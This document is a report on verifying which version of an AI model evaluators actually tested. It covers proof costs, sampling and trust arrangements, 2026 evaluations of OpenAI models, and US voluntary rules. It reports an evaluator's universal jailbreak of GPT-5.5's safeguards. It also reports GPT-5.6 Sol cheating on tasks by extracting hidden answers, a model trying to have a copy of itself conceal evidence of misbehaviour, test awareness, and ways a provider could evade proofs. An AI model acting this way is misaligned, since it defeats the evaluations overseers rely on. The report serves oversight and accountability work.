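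With Sable, a text of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents to prove, so 10,000 such texts would cost about $640. But Solberg designed the system for models whose weights are public. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. An insurer that made one proof per question would reach that number after two tests of 10,000 questions each.

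By default, a FlashProve proof certifies only one token, the model's most likely next word or symbol, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but less strictly. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published protocol, its machine-checked version and the running code match exactly, so the evaluator still has to trust or inspect some software.

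As in earlier systems, the proof covers a rounded model, which may not be the one the insurer serves. In Solberg's tests, the rounded version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, and the two chose the same next token only 86.3% of the time.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) treats this mismatch as a fundamental flaw and proposes running the original model unchanged. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and proves a random sample of the steps, each within a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without any risk of getting caught. Song aims to catch providers that use a cheaper model, and the method may do that well, but it can't certify a score, because changing one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

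FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider can easily afford that for a test of 10,000 questions, but proving every answer it gave to customers would multiply its computing bill by about the same factor.

### Paying less by trusting more

The insurer can cut the bill without trusting anyone new by proving only some of its answers. It first sends all 10,000, and the evaluator then picks 723 at random. If at least 1% of the answers are false, the chance of picking none of them is at most

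0.99^723 ≈ 0.0007.

An insurer that expects to avoid detection can therefore falsify less than 1% of the answers, which lowers the model's measured error by less than one percentage point. The evaluator can compensate by allowing at most 600 mistakes instead of the 700 in the earlier example. A model with a true error of 5% would still almost always pass. The proofs take about two hours instead of 26.

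The other arrangements rely on trust in somebody instead of proofs. At an overhead of 72, answering all 10,000 questions without proofs takes about 22 minutes of GPU time, or roughly $1. The table uses the same model and price of $3 an hour.

| Arrangement | Computing cost | Who can see the weights | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove every answer | $80 | Only the provider | The cryptography and the software |
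| Prove 723 random answers | $8 | Only the provider | The same, and that the provider couldn't predict the sample |
| Run the test in a secure enclave | About $1, if the model fits | Only the provider, unless someone breaks the enclave | The maker of the hardware |
| Have several companies run the test | About $1 each | All of those companies | At least one of the companies |
| Give one evaluator a copy | About $1 | The evaluator | The evaluator |

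Peng and colleagues likewise rate the overhead of secure hardware as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high. The GPU enclave described earlier slowed a small language model only slightly, but a model with 400 billion parameters needs several GPUs, which may not fit in one enclave.

If several companies run the test and disagree, a referee can trace the disagreement to the first step where their calculations differ and redo only that step. This works if at least one company is honest and honest runs give identical results. Solberg notes that ordinary language models can give different results depending on the software and on how many requests a machine handles at once. Song adds that outsiders can't rerun a closed model because they don't have the weights. An evaluator who has the weights saves little by rerunning only a sample, since the whole test costs about a dollar.

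For a provider with valuable weights, the difference between $1 and $80 is probably unimportant. Suppose a leak would cost the insurer $10 million. If handing over a copy raises the chance of a leak by one in 100,000, the expected loss is $100, which is more than the price of proving every answer. A stronger reason than price to hand over a copy is that FlashProve is still a prototype, tested on one model, and an insurer with a different kind of model would first have to adapt it.

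### The price of a fresh question

For short questions, writing the test now costs far more than proving the answers. A proof costs 0.8 cents, which would pay for about one second of work at $30 an hour. Writing a question, or investigating an insurance claim and recording the right decision, takes much longer.

Kang and colleagues compared their proving costs with a 2019 estimate that a moderate-sized dataset costs around $85,000. Their accuracy checks would add between 0.07% and 1.9% to that cost. The estimate is old and concerns training data, which is often easier to label than an expert test is to write. If an expert who earns $100 an hour needs two hours to write and check each question, 10,000 questions cost $2 million. At the $2 per claim assumed earlier, the insurer's test costs $20,000, which is still 250 times as much as the proofs.

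An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore reduce the number of claims in the test first. Using Chernoff's inequality instead of Hoeffding's, as described earlier, cuts the test from 10,000 claims to about 2,800. This saves about $14,400 on claims but less than $60 on proofs.

Sharing a test saves more. An evaluator who audits 20 insurers separately, and shows each one its questions, needs 20 fresh sets, which cost $400,000. If all 20 insurers commit to their models by the same deadline, as in the competition that IBM patented, one $20,000 set is enough, though the chance that at least one bad model passes rises to at most 1.4%. An evaluator who runs the models on its own side can keep the test hidden and use it for many providers, who don't all have to be ready on the same day. Saving on questions is a much better reason to run the models there than saving on proofs.

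In the share-price contest described earlier, by contrast, the market supplied the correct answers for free, so proofs would have been the main expense.

Scores on long tasks are harder to prove. Solberg's price rises to 28 cents for a text of 16,384 tokens, so a 10,000-question test would cost about $2,800 and occupy one GPU for 46 days. A text of 32,000 tokens didn't fit in the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory. An AI agent can easily use more text than that on a large programming task, so evaluators can't yet ask for this kind of proof when testing such agents, however many fresh tasks they can afford.

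## Do present evaluations of frontier models bind the developer?

Outside organizations already test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, but they rely on the developer to tell them which version they are testing. In the four evaluations from 2026 described below, neither the developer nor the tester reported an independent check that customers later received the tested version.

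A developer's motives can also differ from those of our insurer, who wants a high score. When a model is tested for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, its developer may want a low score, because a high one can oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards. When the evaluator tests the safeguards themselves, the developer wants the model to do well.

### Four evaluations of OpenAI models

The evaluator usually gets access to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in its training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model in April 2026, describes two evaluations involving two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)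 covers a biology test by the nonprofit SecureBio.

| Evaluation | Version tested | Could OpenAI see the questions? | Did anyone confirm that the released version was the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, hacking ability (AISI and CAISI) | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one that refuses less | Not specified | No check reported |
| GPT-5.5, safeguards against hacking (AISI) | A version with safeguards, later updated | Yes, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests | No, AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards |
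| GPT-5.6 Sol, software tasks (METR) | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" one | Not specified | No check reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology (SecureBio) | A pre-release checkpoint, one that refuses less, and two set-ups with safeguards | It had at least one of the question sets | No check reported |

A "representative" checkpoint could be identical to the released model or merely similar, and OpenAI doesn't specify which.

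The safeguards test shows most clearly what can go wrong. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a method that got past the safeguards for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified.

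OpenAI supplied those requests, so it could have prepared the safeguards for them. Any such preparation failed, because the attack worked on every request. By the time of the repair, OpenAI also knew the attack, so a pass on the same requests afterwards would have been weaker evidence than a pass on new ones.

METR identifies the version it tested more precisely, as the final checkpoint. However, it reached the model through an API, an interface to OpenAI's servers, so it had to trust OpenAI about which model was answering. METR's tasks, which it also uses to test other models, passed through those servers, so they could leak the same way as the semi-private puzzles described earlier. METR doesn't say in its report whether OpenAI kept copies.

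Even with a known version, METR couldn't settle on a score. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
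|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Anyone who could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could multiply the score by more than 20 without changing the model, so an evaluator needs to fix both the scoring rule and the model version in advance.

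In the biology testing, different scores came from different checkpoints. SecureBio's score of 57.8% on a virology test came from the pre-release checkpoint. On a test of reproducing published biological AI models, the version that refuses less reached 83% of the published performance. OpenAI itself also ran 322 virology questions from SecureBio, so it had those questions in-house.

None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI deliberately swapped a model. They all concern one company, though, and OpenAI itself wrote three of them.

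### How much a change of version can matter

Refusals alone can move a model across a safety threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The model scored 63.3%, below the warning level of 80%. When OpenAI also counted every refusal and incomplete safe answer as correct, the model had 16 more correct answers and a score of 90%. OpenAI used the higher score and treated the model as dangerous, against its commercial interest.

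The software around the model, called the harness, can matter even more, and a hash of the weights is the same whichever harness is used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private test with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% on the same test and cost less to run.

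Developers also apply one version's results to another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model run with extra parallel computation. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the developer decides when the proxy is good enough.

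Models change after release too. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to the Astra system card on September 22, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an update to that model dated October 29. OpenAI also warns that when its system cards compare a new model with older ones, the older scores may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol published in September may therefore describe a different version from the one METR tested in June.

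Some mismatches are accidental. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. AISI found that the interface it used to test Astra often omitted summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI couldn't tell from its test whether the released service had the same fault, but warned that this could undermine monitoring if it did.

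Rerunning a small test on the released model wouldn't settle whether the model had changed. AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of its expert-level hacking tasks in at least one of five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. Those figures are consistent with solving 19 of 21 tasks. If the released version solved 17, the cause could be a different model or chance. Comparing hashes would show any difference in the files.

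### Voluntary rules in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before their release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes a delay in signing that draft to industry pushback.

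On September 9, policy advocates asked Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the detailed framework for these reviews, which was still confidential. Without the text, the public can't check whether a developer has to submit the version it will release, or whether it has to resubmit a model after changing it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms, which commit each company to four layers of control:

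1. Internal controls that monitor the models' abilities and alignment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the process.

As quoted, the first three layers do not require anyone to identify the tested version, freeze it or retest it after a change. The first layer applies "during training and deployment", so an auditor could reasonably ask how a company handles new versions. But an audit of the company's controls does not certify a model. The auditor could find that the monitoring works well without learning whether customers use the checkpoint AISI tested.

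The companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies could include a rule on model versions in the January standards.

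A bill in Illinois would require more outside auditing of AI companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the auditing group AVERI endorsed the bill in April because the audits would verify that companies follow their own safety policies. Such an audit would bind a developer to a tested version only if the developer's policy already required this.

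### Is cooperation enough?

Some evaluators see value in working informally with developers. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. The two informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. METR supports trying out methods of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

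OpenAI's cooperation gave METR information that a sealed test would not. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, including an attempt by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worries that future models may learn to hide such behaviour better. It thinks an ordinary test before release cannot check for this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

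Freezing the model wouldn't solve the problem METR describes. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4. If a model recognises a test, an evaluator may learn more from records of its ordinary work than from testing the same frozen copy again.

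Early access also lets developers fix flaws. AISI found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes such fixes as one purpose of AISI's testing. If a rule had allowed only one test of a finished model, AISI would have found the jailbreak too late, or OpenAI would have had to release a model with a known flaw.

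The case for binding developers starts from the same events. Transformer argues that after the failed recheck, the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, and that outside tests are of limited use if evaluators can't verify the final version and companies don't have to listen to them. It objects to private companies making the final decision, but doesn't claim that the model was dangerous.

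An evaluation result can cost the developer money. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability, it tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also added monitoring to the released service, at "significant compute cost". A lower score might have saved OpenAI some of that expense, but it still reported that Astra had reached the highest level. This supports the view that developers can be trusted, though it doesn't show what a company in financial trouble would do.

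Contracts and reputation deter cheating only if someone is likely to notice it. A contract can require a developer to supply the release version and keep logs of which model answered the evaluator. But the developer holds those logs, and an evaluator that reaches the model through an API can't inspect the model's files. Even if the evaluator finds a discrepancy, the developer's reputation won't suffer if the evaluator can't publish it. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

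Much of this disagreement disappears if evaluators separate early tests from the final one. Early tests help the developer find and repair faults, which means changing the model. The public relies on the final test to learn about the released model, so the developer has to release the same model that was tested. In the GPT-5.5 safeguards test, AISI did the early testing well, but a configuration problem prevented the final test. A formal rule for the final test needn't make the early ones less flexible.

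### The least that would bind a developer

The evidence suggests a minimum that needs no new cryptography. It is an inference from these cases, not an existing standard. After the early tests and repairs, the final test would go like this:

1. The developer lists and commits to every part of its system, as described earlier, including the safeguards and the harness, and digitally signs the single resulting hash.
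2. The evaluator enters the signed hash in a dated public register, along with the model's name, the planned tests and the scoring rule.
3. The evaluator draws or writes new questions and runs the test.
4. At release, the developer signs a statement that the released set-up has the same hash, or names the parts that have changed. An auditor with access to the company's servers recomputes the hashes from the files in use.
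5. After a material change, the evaluator repeats the relevant tests with new questions. Until then, the old score applies only to the old version.

For the list of material changes, which the two sides have to settle in advance, the cases above suggest a starting point.

| What changes | Evidence that it can matter | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Refusals alone moved Astra across a warning level | Abilities and safeguards |
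| Safeguards | AISI couldn't verify the repair to GPT-5.5 | Safeguards, with new attacks |
| Harness | Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with another | Abilities |
| Amount of computation | OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Pro separately in some cases | Abilities that extra computation could improve |

For GPT-5.5, AISI could have compared the hash of the version it received with the hash of the planned release. If the configuration problem was in one of the listed parts, the hashes would have differed, and AISI could have asked for the right version before testing. If there was no time to send it, the register would have shown that nobody outside the company had verified the final safeguards.

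Fresh questions are already available in some fields. Astra scored 100% on a public test built from 41 known software vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from training. OpenAI therefore built another test from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. After training was complete, it also wrote two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. An outside evaluator could do the same, but with a public register to show whether the model or the test came first. A knowledge cutoff alone doesn't freeze the model, because the developer can keep adjusting the weights after that date.

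Long tasks like METR's are harder to replace. At $100 an hour, timing one expert on a 40-hour task costs $4,000, not including the cost of designing the task. An evaluator might have to reuse some of these tasks and keep a smaller fresh set for the final test.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. AISI had limited time to test Astra's reasoning and couldn't complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. In a 30-day review, the parties could spend the first three weeks finding and repairing faults, then freeze the model for the last week. If the final test revealed a serious flaw, they would need to delay the release or publish the failure.

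Some repairs shouldn't wait for a retest. If attackers discover a new jailbreak after release, the developer should block it at once, record the new hash and let the evaluator test the change afterwards. Until then, the register would list the new safeguards as untested.

A dishonest developer could still sign a false statement, or send the evaluator's requests to a different model from the one it had registered. The auditor's inspection in step 4 would make this riskier, and the checks on models in service described earlier could also help. The signature would also make it easier to prove that a statement was false, because a developer can argue about what it meant by calling a checkpoint "representative", but can't plausibly argue about a signed hash that doesn't match the files on its servers.
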